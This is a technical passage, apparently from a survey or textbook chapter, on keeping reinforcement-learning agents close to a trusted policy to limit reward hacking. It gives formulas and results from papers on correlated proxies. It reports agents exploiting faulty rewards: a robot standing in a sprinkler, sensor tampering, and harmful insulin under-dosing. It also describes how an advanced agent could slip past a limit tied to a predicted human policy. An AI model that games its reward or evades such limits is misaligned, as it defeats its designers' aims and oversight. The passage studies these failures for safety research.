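The method does have an advantage when the evidence may be unreliable. Suppose one theory says harm means someone was hurt, and another says it means a sensor recorded someone being hurt. While the sensor works, both theories fit the evidence equally well, so a cautious enough guardrail keeps both. If the first theory also counts tampering with the sensor as harm, the guardrail can block the agent's first attempt to tamper. A rule that refers only to the sensor reading would not block that attempt.

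### Staying close to a trusted policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that training an agent with constraints "simply shifts the difficulty" from writing a reward to writing constraints and weights. In their method, designers choose a policy that already behaves acceptably, such as ordinary human driving, and the agent may improve on it only without straying too far from it. Designers therefore don't have to list the harms to avoid.

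Designers usually write a reward with familiar behaviour in mind. Among ordinary drivers, a high average speed goes with short journeys, so speed looks like a good reward. In Pan and colleagues' traffic task, the two no longer go together when a car stops before merging onto the motorway. Human drivers hardly ever do this, and nobody considered it when choosing the reward.

The method compares policies by their *occupancy measure* $\mu(s,a)$, which is roughly the share of its time that a policy spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. The distance from the trusted policy is

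$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\text{trusted}}(s,a)} - 1.$$

Suppose the trusted driver spends 1% of the time standing on the slip road, and the rest of the driving stays the same. A policy that stands there 2% of the time has a distance of 0.01, and one that stands there half the time has a distance of about 24. If the trusted driver never stands there, the formula divides by zero and the distance is infinite for any policy that does. The limit on distance then acts as a hard constraint against standing there, even though nobody wrote one.

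The agent then maximises its written reward minus a penalty for distance:

$$\max_\pi\; V_{\text{written}}(\pi) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the written reward and $r$ is its correlation with the real aim, both under the trusted policy. If the correlation is perfect, the penalty disappears. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the new policy serves the real aim at least as well as the trusted one if the written reward rises by at least $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}$ standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.6, the required rise is 0.08 standard deviations for the policy that stands on the slip road 2% of the time and 3.9 for the one that stands there half the time.

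#### Why the limit applies to states

Developers of language models already use a similar limit, but it usually compares the two policies' choices in each situation. Small differences in choices can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment with a reward for saving money, a policy gives only slightly less insulin each time than the trusted policy, but the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range. A limit on occupancy detects the drift because the patient ends up in states that the trusted policy rarely reaches.

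Laidlaw and colleagues tested both limits on three tasks from Pan and colleagues' study of faulty rewards, and on a tomato-watering robot that can get undeserved reward by standing in a sprinkler. The table gives the median score on the real aim, where higher is better. Scores for traffic and diabetes are in thousands.

| Task | Trusted policy | No limit | Limit on choices | Limit on occupancy | Trained on the real aim |
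|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Every agent did much worse than the trusted policy without a limit, and better with a limit on occupancy. But in the pandemic task, the gain was small compared with what an agent trained on the real aim achieved. Staying close to a mediocre policy prevents disasters, but it also prevents most of the possible improvement. The formula penalises unfamiliar states whether they are good or bad, so it would also penalise a treatment that kept blood sugar steadier than any doctor had managed.

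#### How much to trust the limit

These scores somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the researchers chose the best penalty for each task by measuring the real aim, which designers would not be able to do. Designers would have to estimate $r$, and an estimate that is too high makes the penalty too small. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead train the agent against the worst real aim that would fit a given correlation. Their policies did better in the worst case, and performance varied less when the correlation changed. But they too had to try several values of $r$ for each task, and they write that there is no principled way to choose the best one.

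They also found that the penalty, infinite in theory, is finite in practice. It depends on a neural network's estimate of how often the trusted policy visits each state, and the network in Laidlaw and colleagues' version had too little training to estimate this well. Some agents still visited states that the trusted policy never visits. Training the network for longer reduced this considerably.

The trusted policy may itself be an estimate. The limit on a language model is usually defined relative to a model that predicts what people would write, because nobody has people's actual policy in a form a program can use. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that the usual limit on choices becomes unreliable for a sufficiently advanced agent when the trusted policy is a Bayesian prediction of this kind. A predictor that is unsure what a person would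 do has to give some probability to things the person would never do, and the agent can then do those things while staying within the limit. Today's systems are too weak to show exactly this failure, according to the paper, but an experiment with a language model suggested that the result could matter in practice. The paper proposes a theoretical alternative, which is to replace "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

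### What people still have to supply

All four methods replace a list of prohibitions with other information from people, and each kind can be wrong in a different way.

| Method | What people supply | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Asking before changing anything | a list of features and answers to questions | nobody listed the feature, or the user said yes without foreseeing the result |
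| Learning from demonstrations | a reward, demonstrations and the kinds of rule to consider | a wrong reward hides a rule or creates a false one, and unvisited places look forbidden |
| Blocking plausible harm | theories with prior probabilities, evidence about harm and two thresholds | the true theory is missing, or the thresholds block everything useful |
| Staying close to a trusted policy | a policy, a written reward and an estimate of their quality | the policy has bad habits, or the estimate is too optimistic |

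The hot-water tank shows how much these differences matter. Its owners forgot about temperature, so the agent let the tank run almost empty and later heated only the top. Suppose a caretaker had previously run the tank by hand for a year, always keeping at least 40 litres in it and using both heating elements.

Protecting features by default would help only if someone had listed temperature as a feature. Even then, every refill changes the temperature, so the owners would still have to write the rule they forgot, which is how much change is acceptable. The harm bound would need complaints about cold showers, or at least a theory in which an almost empty tank causes them.

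The caretaker's records would help even if nobody had thought of temperature. Keeping the tank nearly empty uses less energy, but the caretaker never did it, so a program that learns from demonstrations would infer a rule against low levels. Limiting how far the agent can depart from the caretaker's policy would also keep the level up, and it would discourage heating only the top of the tank, because the caretaker never did that for long.

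Examples can therefore protect something that nobody has named, which neither a list of prohibitions nor a list of permissions can do, but they protect accidental habits equally well. The caretaker may have kept 40 litres in the tank to keep showers warm, or because the gauge was hard to read below that level. The records would look the same either way, and an agent that learned from them would keep the 40 litres even after someone had replaced the gauge. To correct this, the owners would have to find out the reason and write it down.
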